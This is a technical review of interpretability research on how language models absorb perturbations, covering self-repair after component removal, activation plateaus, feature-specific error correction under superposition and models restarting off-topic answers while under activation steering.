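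About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are negative, so most directions get at least some correction. But whether a random vector shrinks along its own direction depends on the average eigenvalue, which the count alone doesn't determine. If the 3,000 negative eigenvalues were all −0.1 and the other 1,096 were all 0.1, the average would be −0.046. Each layer would remove about 5% of a random vector, and 16 such layers would remove about half. If the positive eigenvalues were 0.3 instead, the average would be slightly above zero, and the vector would grow.

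The network may correct mean-difference vectors more than random ones, and also amplify them more, because its layers write mainly in a limited set of directions. In the layers of Llama where correction is most active, 500 to 800 directions account for 80% of the variation in a layer's contributions. A random vector has only 12% to 20% of its squared length along that many directions. A mean-difference vector probably has more, since it is built from the model's own activations, which are sums of such contributions.

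The missing experiment is to add a steering vector or a random vector of the same length as $c_\ell$, then measure how much the next layer writes along the added vector and in other directions.

### GPT-2 has plateaus without this mechanism

Plateaus don't require opposition between neighbouring layers. GPT-2 has clear plateaus without it, and the Phi models also have stable regions without it. Gemma has the opposition, but the evidence for plateaus there is mixed. Overall, there is no clear sign that the two go together.

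The depths don't match well either. Plateaus in GPT-2 Large build up over many layers, while the opposition is mostly between adjacent layers.

GPT-2's layers could still correct perturbations despite these results. The cosine compares two whole contributions, but a plateau depends on how a contribution changes when its input changes. A layer could write at right angles to its predecessor on ordinary text and still counteract the perturbation when its input is perturbed. Computing the same Jacobians for GPT-2 would test this.

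Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain the absence. GPT-2 and Phi-3 both use dropout during training, which randomly sets some of the numbers in the sublayers' outputs to zero. The explanation makes sense, because a layer can't reliably cancel an earlier contribution if random parts of that contribution and of its own output are missing. But the two families also differ from the others in other ways, and no one has trained matching models with and without dropout to check.

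### Repair after a component is removed

Before researchers studied added vectors this way, they had found that models compensate for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one layer's attention output at the last token by replacing it with the output from a different prompt, and repeated this with 15 replacements.

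They first measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much the layer's output raises the score of the model's top answer when that output goes straight to the unembedding. Removing a layer should lower the score by at least that much, since later layers that depend on it might fail too. For most layers, removal lowered the score by less than the direct effect.

In the examples, a later attention layer compensated by contributing more to the answer than before, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

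A backup that takes over when something is missing would not respond when something is added, but an MLP that offsets earlier output could respond to both changes. Suppose an attention head raises a score by 1 and an MLP lowers it by 0.7 in response, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the MLP's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. If an experimenter instead doubles the head's output and the MLP responds in proportion, the score rises by only 0.3. Of the two, only the MLP's response looks like a candidate for correcting a steering vector, but McGrath and colleagues tested removal, not addition.

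The model was trained without dropout, so no components were deliberately disabled during training. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes break components by itself, which would favor networks that have backups.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect on general text by removing one attention head at a time. They defined self-repair as the head's direct effect on the correct token's score minus the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

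"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports that when many later attention heads are removed, the components after them partly compensate. This self-repair occurred across several model families, but it was incomplete and uneven. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. The neurons involved also varied, which is evidence against a dedicated repair circuit. In the last MLP of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most for a particular head on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

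### Repair by normalisation

Some of the repair that Rushing and Nanda found comes from the final normalisation step, which has no purpose of this kind. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which raises the scores that the other components produce. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the removal, $z$ is the correct token's original score and $e$ is the head's direct effect, the score changes by

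$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z \;-\; \frac{S}{S'}\,e .$$

This assumes that the replacement output has no direct effect of its own and that no other component responds. With $z=15$, $e=0.5$ and a ratio of 1.02, the change is $0.30-0.51=-0.21$, so a 2% difference in length offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

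This effect tends to work the other way under steering. An added vector usually makes the stream longer, so normalisation shrinks the scores that the rest of the model produces. If a perpendicular vector half as long as the activation remains at the last layer, the stream is 12% longer. Assuming the vector favours neither of two tokens, a 5-point lead of one over the other shrinks to 4.5, and the odds between them fall from 148 to 1 to about 87 to 1. Normalisation therefore limits the size of the perturbation but also lowers the model's confidence in the right word.

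In a smaller experiment that comes closer to steering, Rushing and Nanda multiplied a head's output by three and added it to the residual stream that feeds the same head. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, and the drop was proportional to the amount added. So GPT-2 has at least one component that counteracts an addition, even without opposition between neighbouring layers. But other heads contributed more when they received their own output, which would amplify a perturbation.

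### Deleting and swapping layers

Models can also work without one of their layers. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token.

That range evidently excludes the first layer. Deleting or swapping it ruined predictions in every model, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, without which the later layers receive input they can't use. Swapping the last two layers also broke some models. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

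Deleting a layer subtracts its contribution from the residual stream, so this too is a perturbation, though it may be a small one. If the contribution is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and a fifth as long, removing it turns the activation by about 11 degrees, less than many steering vectors do. Most predictions could survive that without any correction by the later layers.

Lad and colleagues favour an explanation based on redundancy. Many components push toward the same prediction, and the residual connections carry each one's output to the end of the network even if another fails. Redundancy would also help a steered model without removing the perturbation, since components unaffected by the steering vector would still support sensible words.

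Lad and colleagues also describe neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens. These neurons become common near the end of the network, where they outnumber the neurons that raise scores. They might suppress unsuitable tokens that a perturbation promotes, which would fit the finding by Jaca and colleagues that small perturbations shrink in the last layers. But Lad and colleagues identified the neurons from their weights and didn't test how they respond to a perturbation.

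### Moving an activation somewhere else

Deleting a layer leaves most of the activation intact. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts replaced the activation altogether and watched whether later layers brought it back. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations before every attention and MLP sublayer on 1,000 pieces of text, and found the two directions, $p_1$ and $p_2$, along which the activations varied most. They then laid a grid, typically ten points by ten, over the plane of those two directions. Each grid point $(z_1, z_2)$ gave a new activation,

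$$x = \mu + z_1 p_1 + z_2 p_2 ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all the recorded activations. They inserted these at different depths while the model processed the line "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

The full paper and a shorter conference version of *Transformer Dynamics* both report that the outcome depends on depth, but they disagree on how:

| Layer where the activation was moved | Conference version | Full paper |
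|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pulled back toward the original state | Highly variable, often ending far away |
| 7 | Pulled back toward the original state | Recovered fairly well |
| 15 and 23 | Moved elsewhere | Recovered fairly well |
| 31 | Moved elsewhere | Ended even further away |

The plots and the full paper's text agree only that activations moved at layer 7 recover and that those moved at layer 31 don't. We can learn little from the failure at layer 31, because it is the last layer and almost nothing remains that could correct the change. The plots and text may disagree partly because they use different measures. The plots show the direction in which activations moved over the next 12 sublayers, while the text also compares their distance from the undisturbed run. These measures can give different results because an activation can start moving toward its original path and still end up far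 from it.

The inserted activations may also have disturbed the network more at some depths than at others. Activations grow with depth, and $\mu$ averages over all depths. At layer 0, the replacement was therefore probably much longer than a natural activation, and the early layers' contributions would have changed it little. That would explain the poor recovery in the full paper, but not the pull reported in the conference version.

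Even at layer 7, a return within the plane is weak evidence of correction. The replacement discards everything in the original activation outside two of its 4,096 dimensions, including nearly all its information about the prompt. Later layers can recover some of that information through attention if the activations at earlier positions are intact. But those layers also add much the same average contribution to any activation at a given depth, which alone could move an altered activation back toward the usual path in the plane.

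## Is this robustness error correction, or something simpler?

Theory gives a reason to expect some error correction, whichever components do it. Researchers widely assume that language models use superposition, storing more features than an activation has dimensions, so the features overlap slightly. A network that computes with overlapping features has to limit the interference this overlap causes, and a mechanism that does this would also absorb some of the perturbations experimenters add. In the best test so far, models treated directions that are probably features differently from mixtures of those directions, as the theory predicts, but simpler explanations fit much of the same evidence.

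### Why overlapping features interfere

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A model that uses nearly perpendicular directions can therefore store many more features, though they interfere with each other somewhat.

Three features in two dimensions show the problem. Their directions are $f_1=(1,\,0)$, $f_2=(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $f_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$, spaced 120 degrees apart. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, and the model reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. Ideally, the reading would be 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one.

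| Active features | Activation | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors in these readings are called interference. A threshold that counts any reading above 0.25 as 1 and everything else as 0 removes them in the first two rows. It fails in the third row, where the features cancel and leave no signal, so it works only if few features are active at once. Any repair also has to be nonlinear, because a linear rule would scale the errors and the signal by the same factor.

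In a language model the overlaps are smaller but far more numerous. With typical cosines of 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features change the reading of an inactive one by about $\sqrt{100}/64 \approx 0.16$. But among 100,000 inactive features, the largest error would be about 0.7, which could easily look like a real signal.

### Computing without letting the errors grow

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network could compute with such features. The basic task is to take $m$ yes-or-no features and determine, for every pair, whether both are active. With one neuron per pair, 10,000 features would require about 50 million neurons. The paper's design needs on the order of $m^{2/3}$ neurons, or about 460 before constants and logarithmic factors, which may be large.

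Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and responds only if at least two of them are active. The network checks whether both features in a particular pair are active by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both. Some of those neurons respond because of other features, but few features are active at once, so the average is close to the right answer.

It is only close, though, and the next layer computes with the leftover error. In a deep network built only from such layers, the error could grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with an error-correction layer, which outputs the same features with less interference. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each computing layer multiplies the error by 5 and each correction divides it by 10. An initial error of 0.02 would never exceed 0.1 with correction, but without it the error would reach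 2.5 after three computing layers, which is larger than the signal.

The correction works only if the incoming error is small, on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. A network of this kind should therefore absorb small perturbations and pass on larger ones, which roughly matches an activation plateau. Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 only "weak evidence" for error correction in real models.

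That caution seems right. Their networks have no attention and no residual stream, and their features are binary and rarely active. Their proof also shows only that correction makes deep computation possible in their design, not that every network computing in superposition needs it. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first lower bounds on the complexity of such computation, but those bounds limit how small a network can be and don't show how it handles interference.

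### Signal, noise and steering vectors

An active feature produces one large reading, while interference produces many small ones. So the network should respond more to a push along a single feature than to an equally long push spread over many. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this property feature-specific error correction. For example, a push of length 1 along one feature changes its reading by 1. A push of the same length spread evenly over 100 perpendicular features changes each reading by only 0.1, which a threshold of 0.25 would remove.

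If models have error correction, their layers should preserve a steering vector that points exactly along a feature, and remove small components along other features. Suppose a steering vector of length 1 has a cosine of 0.8 with the intended feature. The remainder then has length 0.6. If it is spread evenly over 100 other features, it adds only 0.06 to the reading of each, and the layers would remove it. If it is concentrated in one unwanted feature, such as a topic that happened to dominate the data, it adds 0.6 to that feature's reading and would survive.

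This would explain why steering can change the behaviour without damaging the grammar, why random vectors often have so little effect, and why some vectors of ordinary length make the text incoherent. But this explanation holds only if real models have thresholds of this kind around their features.

### A first test with a flawed baseline

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for this effect in the same GPT-2 experiments where they found the plateaus. They had no list of the model's features, so they pushed one natural activation toward another, a direction they expected to combine a couple of hundred features. For comparison, they pushed it toward an artificial activation drawn from a distribution with matching covariance. The output changed sooner when they pushed toward the natural activation. They took this as a sign that such a push is concentrated in fewer features and reaches the correction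 threshold earlier.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. The direction from the original activation $h$ to the target $x$ is $x-h$. Moving along it adds the features of $x$ but also subtracts $h$, which weakens every feature that was active. The outcome could therefore depend on the weakened features rather than the added ones.

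They replaced $x-h$ with $x_1-x_2$, the difference between two activations unrelated to $h$, and ran GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens, perturbing the activations before layer 6. Without the subtraction of $h$, perturbations were less disruptive for both natural and artificial targets, and the gap between the two almost vanished. Both of the original directions contained $-h$, so its presence alone doesn't explain why one was more disruptive than the other. Heimersheim later added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the result.

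The choice of baseline also affected the results for sparse autoencoders. Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction changed the output far more than a random push of the same length, and called these errors pathological. Against the new baselines, the gap mostly closed, although the result varied by layer. The autoencoders' individual feature directions all had more influence on the output than completely random directions, but only some had more than the new baseline. Features from autoencoders that use fewer features per activation had more influence.

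Random directions are evidently a weak baseline, because natural activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a model may respond strongly to the high-variance ones whether or not they represent features. A better test has to measure an effect that high sensitivity alone wouldn't produce.

### Comparing a direction with its mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (June 2026) compare pushes along two candidate features with pushes along mixtures of the two. If the model has a separate threshold for each feature, a mixed push should have to be larger to cross either threshold, because only part of it acts on each feature.

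They start from the last-token activations of 30 five-token snippets of web text, usually at layer 2. They rotate each activation $h$ by an angle $\alpha$ toward a perpendicular direction, keeping its length fixed, which adds $\lVert h\rVert\sin\alpha$ along that direction. Then they run the remaining layers and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved, taking the median over the 30 snippets. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest $\alpha$ at which this median distance exceeds a threshold.

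The threshold differs from pair to pair. For each direction in a pair, they find the largest distance that any angle produces, then set the threshold at half the smaller of the two distances so that both directions reach it. They first tried one threshold for all pairs, but no single value worked because the most sensitive directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive ones (by KL divergence).

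Next they mix the two directions, after making them exactly perpendicular:

$$d(\varphi) = d_1\cos\varphi + d_2\sin\varphi .$$

At $\varphi=0$ this is the first direction, at 90 degrees it is the second, and at 45 degrees it is an even mixture. They find the plateau-breaking angle $\alpha(\varphi)$ for a range of mixtures and plot each one as a point with the coordinates

$$X = \frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}, \qquad Y = \frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2},$$

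where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the angles for the two pure directions. Dividing by their sines puts the pure directions at a distance of 1 from the origin, even if one is much more sensitive than the other.

The final step is to fit a curve called a superellipse,

$$X^p + Y^p = 1 ,$$

and read off the exponent $p$. At $p=2$ the curve is a circle, so a mixture breaks the plateau at the same length as a pure push. As $p$ grows, the curve bulges toward a square. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has $X=Y=2^{-1/p}$, so its length relative to a pure push is

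$$\sqrt{2}\cdot 2^{-1/p} = 2^{\frac12-\frac1p}.$$

This ratio is exactly 1 at $p=2$ and 1.06 at $p=2.42$, so at $p=2.42$ the mixture has to be about 6% longer than a pure push. If a pure push breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, the mixture breaks it at about 21.3 degrees. If the thresholds were completely separate, $p$ would be infinite and the mixture would have to be 41% longer.

### Why an exponent of 2 can't favour every feature

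The curve comes from a model of the response in which each feature $f_i$ has a weight $w_i$ and contributes according to the push $v$ along it:

$$R(v) = F\!\left(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p\right).$$

At $p=2$, the sum equals $v^\top A v$ for a single symmetric matrix $A$, however many features go into it. In $d$ dimensions, $A$ has only $d$ eigenvectors, so the sum can't have a separate peak for each feature when there are many more than $d$ features.

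It can't even favour two perpendicular features over all their mixtures. Writing $Q(v)$ for $v^\top A v$, we have

$$Q\!\left(\tfrac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt2}\right) + Q\!\left(\tfrac{d_1-d_2}{\sqrt2}\right) = Q(d_1)+Q(d_2).$$

The two even mixtures get the same total response as the two pure directions, so they can't both be weaker than both pure directions.

The three features in two dimensions make the same point. A push of length 1 along $f_1$ gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, whose squares add up to 1.5. A push perpendicular to $f_1$, halfway between $f_2$ and the opposite of $f_3$, gives 0, 0.87 and −0.87, whose squares also add up to 1.5. In fact every direction gives 1.5, so squares can't pick out the features at all. Sixth powers can, since they add up to 1.03 along the feature and 0.84 in between. (Features that overlap this heavily require an exponent above 4. For perpendicular features,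 anything above 2 is enough.)

### What the test found

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried three kinds of candidate features. The first are contrastive directions, which are mean-difference vectors for 14 concepts such as wealth and gender, 10 human languages and 9 programming languages. The second are directions from a sparse autoencoder. The third are directions from MELBO, a method by Andrew Mack and Alex Turner that searches for the steering vectors that change later activations most.

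The three controls were random directions, the directions along which natural activations vary most (found by PCA), and averages of 30 differences between randomly paired activations. The averaged differences are the most demanding control because they are computed the same way as contrastive directions, except that the paired texts don't differ by a common concept.

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Extra length for an even mixture |
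|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

(The last column applies the formula for even mixtures to the means.)

The contrastive result is the strongest. It rests on 318 pairs in Gemma 2 9B and also held in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across changes to the model, layers, threshold, text source and response measure. Gradually rotating 40 of the contrastive pairs toward random directions lowered the exponent steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The evidence from MELBO is weaker, because its interval almost reaches 2 and because the method selects directions to which the model responds strongly.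 Such directions are likely to be local peaks of sensitivity, so the model would respond more strongly to them than to their mixtures.

A tilted ellipse could also produce exponents above 2, and the test doesn't fully exclude it because the researchers fitted only mixtures of the form $d_1+d_2$, never $d_1-d_2$. If the effects of the two directions on the later activation partly oppose each other, with a cosine of about −0.11, an even mixture has to be 6% longer than a push along one direction to break the plateau, even though the response is purely quadratic. When such cosines are equally likely to be positive or negative, they raise the mean of $p$ above 2 but leave the median at 2. The contrastive median was 2.30, so random tilts can't be the whole explanation, but a consistent tilt could be. Testing $d_1-d_2$ would distinguish these explanations, because a true exponent above 2 would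 make both mixtures break the plateau later than a push along one direction, while a tilted ellipse would make one break it later and the other sooner.

### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers also tried their test on a small artificial network whose features they did know. The network, designed by Dmitry Vaintrob, receives a list of 4,096 to 16,384 numbers. Two of them are 1 and the rest are 0, with noise added to all of them. The network has to remove the noise using only 1,024 neurons. Each neuron applies $\tanh^3$, which shrinks small inputs much more than large ones. It turns 0.1 into about 0.001 but 1 into 0.44, so a signal 10 times as large as the noise ends up more than 400 times as large as the noise.

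The exponent for the true features was between 3 and 3.4, and was highest in the network with the most features per neuron. In one example, the plateau ended at a push length of 4.1 to 4.3 along single features, 4.70 along an even mixture, and 5.93 along random directions.

Imperfect directions gave lower exponents, with $p$ only 2.3 to 2.6 at a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore suspect that the true features of language models have exponents well above 2.4, and that their contrastive directions only approximate those features. They may be right, but the artificial network is too simple to be used to estimate the exponents in language models. It shows that the test detects error correction in a network built to perform it, but doesn't rule out other causes of a high exponent.

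### A high exponent doesn't identify a feature

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find new features by searching for the directions with the highest exponents. In preliminary experiments, the search found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features, and they concluded that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

Passing the test may not even be necessary for a direction to be a feature. In a later forum post, Ferreira da Silva reports applying the test to Qwen3.6 27B with directions from the J-lens, an Anthropic method that assigns a direction to each token in the vocabulary. The J-lens had worked well in other respects, but 100 pairs of its directions for Chinese words failed the test, while contrastive directions in the same model passed. Ferreira da Silva became less confident in both the J-lens and the exponent. Either J-lens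 directions are useful without being features of the model, or the test misses some features.

A high exponent doesn't require superposition, either. Suppose a network has two perpendicular features and two neurons, each of which responds to one feature and outputs zero until that feature's value exceeds 1. A push along one feature gets a response once its length passes 1, while an even mixture of the two has to pass 1.41, so $p$ is infinite. Because the features are perpendicular, the network has no interference to correct. A high exponent can therefore indicate separate thresholds, but it doesn't show what purpose they serve.

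### Would any competent model have plateaus?

In 2024, a reader replied to Heimersheim and Mendel's post that plateaus might need no special theory. The explanation, which doesn't depend on superposition, is that many different inputs call for the same behaviour. For instance, changing the worked examples before an exam question changes the activations a little but leaves the correct answer the same. A model that answers correctly must therefore be insensitive to many small changes. If it also reads information along particular directions, a random push will mostly miss those directions and have less effect than a push along one of them.

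Heimersheim agreed that the results couldn't show whether a model uses superposition, but thought they still needed some kind of error-correction explanation. That is fair, because the reader's argument explains why a model would be insensitive to irrelevant differences, but not how. Training could produce this insensitivity by teaching the model to correct errors, or by keeping those differences from ever affecting later layers.

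The simplest version of the reader's argument doesn't predict the result of the exponent test, which came later. If the later layers respond linearly to a push, the squared distance they produce is a quadratic form, so $p$ should be 2, ignoring tilts. The argument can account for a higher exponent by adding thresholds, as in the two-neuron example, but then the explanation for the higher exponent is the thresholds.

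The two accounts make different predictions about crowding. If thresholds exist to suppress interference, they should matter more when a model packs more features into each dimension, as in Vaintrob's network. Among models trained to the same accuracy on the same text, narrower ones should then have higher exponents. If only correct behaviour matters, width should make little difference, and the size of the plateau should depend on the task instead. For example, a push of the same length along a feature for "seven" should matter when the model is adding numbers but hardly at all when it is describing a sunset.

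### Learned robustness

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim themselves raise the possibility that plateaus reflect a general robustness that models learn in training, perhaps in the form of broad basins of attraction, whether or not the models also correct interference.

General robustness has trouble explaining the exponents, because it gives no reason for a model to respond differently to a wealth direction than to an average of random differences. But the plateaus' width might come from learned robustness and their exact shape from the model's features. The exponent measures only the shape, and the length of an even mixture differs by only about 5% between the contrastive directions and the controls, so the exponent leaves most of the plateau unexplained.

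Training experiments could distinguish the two explanations. If robustness comes from disturbances during training, adding noise to the activations during training should widen the plateaus, mainly in the directions of the noise. If plateaus come from suppressing interference between overlapping features, they should appear even without added noise, because the interference itself acts as noise. GPT-2 has plateaus, but it was trained with dropout, which adds noise, so its plateaus are consistent with both explanations.

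Finlayson and colleagues cite Hänni and colleagues' theory but use "error correction" more broadly. They mean that unusual activations become more natural as they pass through the layers, whereas Hänni and colleagues mean that a layer removes interference and keeps the features. A network could make an unusual activation more natural by overwriting it instead of repairing it, so the passive-dynamics hypothesis doesn't depend on superposition.

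### Return to a curved surface

The last rival explanation does not assume that features are fixed directions. Natural activations may lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space, and the layers may push activations back onto this surface when they leave it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider this broadly consistent with their results.

To see how this differs from correcting fixed features, suppose a layer moves every point to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. At (1, 0), it erases a small horizontal push and preserves a vertical one. At (0, 1), it does the opposite. Whether a direction counts as signal or error therefore depends on where the activation is, whereas a feature in Hänni and colleagues' theory has the same direction everywhere.

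Some evidence supports curved surfaces, such as the loop that the days of the week form in Llama. The artificial activations of Giglemiani and colleagues also fit this account better. If the layers protected each feature separately, any sum of a few features should have a plateau. But their sums of autoencoder features lacked the plateaus that natural activations have, and they conclude that natural activations aren't just "bags of SAE latents." However, the autoencoder's features may not be the model's own, which would weaken this evidence against separate protection.

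On the other hand, the contrastive exponents stayed above 2 when the starting activations came from Chinese Wikipedia or computer code instead of English web text. This suggests that the same directions stand out in different parts of activation space. But each exponent comes from a median over 30 activations, which could hide large differences between them. A sharper test would measure the plateau-breaking angle of one direction separately at hundreds of natural activations. If features are fixed directions, a wealth direction should break the plateau at a smaller angle than its mixtures almost everywhere. If the layers return activations to a curved surface, it should do so only where it runs along that surface.

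## Can a model recover after steering has already changed its text?

If a model doesn't correct for the steering within a forward pass, a stray token becomes part of the text, and the model can react to it on later passes. At least one large model sometimes stops partway through an off-topic answer, writes something like "wait, that's not right" and returns to the question while the steering is still on. But steered text, and the internal states that produced it, can also make later text worse.

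### Restarts in Llama 3.3 70B

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call this recovery endogenous steering resistance. They asked five models 38 how-to questions, such as how to organise a closet or add two fractions. At every token of the answer, they added the direction of an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature to the residual stream. They chose the features at random, after excluding abstract ones and any that were strongly active in the model's normal answer. They tuned the strength for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt.

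A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over, then scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the boosted topic. A response counts as a recovery if its last attempt scores higher than its first.

Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. About half of those restarts improved the answer, so the model recovered in 3.8% of all steered responses. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in under 1% of responses. None of the 7,892 responses generated without steering contained a restart.

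In one example, the researchers asked how to calculate a probability and boosted a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The score rose from 0 to 75. The new answer contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a rule about how light bends, so the steering was still having some effect.

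The model recovered even without a sparse autoencoder, in 3.6% of 278 responses steered with vectors built from random Wikipedia articles. Restarts were most common slightly below the tuned steering strength, while stronger steering made the text repeat itself and left little to recover.

The gap between models may not be due to size alone. The researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B at 41% of its depth and the other models at 48% to 62%, so Llama had a larger share of its layers left to respond. They also picked Llama's layer partly because it gave clearer recoveries. But they picked the layer for Gemma 2 27B in a similar way, and that model still recovered in under 1% of responses.

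### Does the model react to the steering or to the text?

When a steered model restarts its answer, it may be detecting the disturbance in its activations, or it may only be treating the text about body positions as a mistake. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered, off-topic answers, gave them to an unsteered copy of Llama 3.3 70B as the start of its own answer, and let it continue freely.

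| Condition | Started over | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, 500-character opening | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,100 characters | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,500 characters | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 2,000 characters | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | 2–3% | about 50% |

(The steered rate is below 7.4% because the test used questions that had produced long off-topic answers, which excludes those where the model restarted early.)

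The unsteered copy saw only the text, so off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. Steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. Multiplying the two columns gives a recovery rate of roughly 7% to 13% without steering and 1% to 1.5% with it. These results can be explained without assuming that the steered model detects the steering vector, though the test doesn't prove that it relies on text alone.

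Even the unsteered copy usually didn't announce a restart. It may often have returned to the question without saying so, which the judge doesn't count. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect these silent recoveries, but it was unreliable. A human rater gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 for recovery to responses that this judge had rated 8 or more. The rate of silent recovery is therefore unknown.

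Getting a model to restart more often doesn't make its restarts more likely to help. When the researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it drifted off topic, it started over in 31.7% of responses and recovered in 14.8%, so still only about half of the restarts helped. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on written examples of self-correction made it start over more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed flat. These two results, along with the 95% success rate without steering, suggest that the continuing steering limits the quality of the new attempt.

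### What keeps the answer on topic afterwards?

Once the model has written a few sentences about probability, they make it more likely to stay on that topic. To test whether this is enough to sustain a recovery, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text for 447 recoveries. Steered answers with no opening scored 8.7 for relevance. Steered continuations of an on-topic opening scored 30.4. The researchers supplied these openings, which were written without steering and matched the length of the text that followed the model's own restart. The text the model actually wrote after restarting scored 54.5.

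The supplied opening therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest several possible sources for the rest. The model's own correction may be more useful context than a generic opening, or restarting may activate other internal mechanisms. The model might also use the disturbance as information about what to suppress.

Selection could also explain much of the gap, because all 447 episodes were successful recoveries, while the continuations from supplied openings included good and bad ones. If half of all restarts led to text that scores 90 and half to text that scores 10, purely by luck, the overall average would be 50, but the successful ones would average 90. Comparing only the successful ones with an unselected group that also averages 50 would show a 40-point gap with no special mechanism behind it. A fairer test would return to the moment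 just after each restart, generate many new continuations with the steering on, and average all their scores.

### Switching off 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for internal features that contribute to restarts. They paired the model's normal answers with either the right or the wrong questions and used a search tool from Goodfire to find features whose activity differed between the two. They found 26 such features and set them to zero while steering the model.

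Switching off the 26 features reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, or from about 185 responses to 137. First attempts scored about the same with the features on or off. Switching off random features with similar activity didn't reduce recoveries, which came to 4.2%. The 26 features therefore seem to help cause restarts, but most restarts happen without them.

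A repeat on 20 new questions gives only weak support. The recovery rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8% with all 26 features off, a difference of about three responses in samples of about 240. Switching off only the 18 features that are more active on off-topic text gave a rate of 3.3%, and switching off only the other 8 gave 2.9%. If the features simply detected off-topic text, switching off those 8 shouldn't have lowered the rate.

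The 26 features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part of answers that later recovered as in answers that needed no correction. The researchers had found these features by comparing matched and mismatched answers from an unsteered model, so the higher activity doesn't show that the features detect steering.

### Why a restart isn't passive dynamics

The passive-dynamics hypothesis concerns correction within one forward pass, but a restart comes after steering has already changed the text. A restart can also happen without a perturbed activation to correct, as it did in the unsteered copy. Restarts mostly fix relevance rather than fluency, since a paragraph about body positions can be off topic but still fluent.

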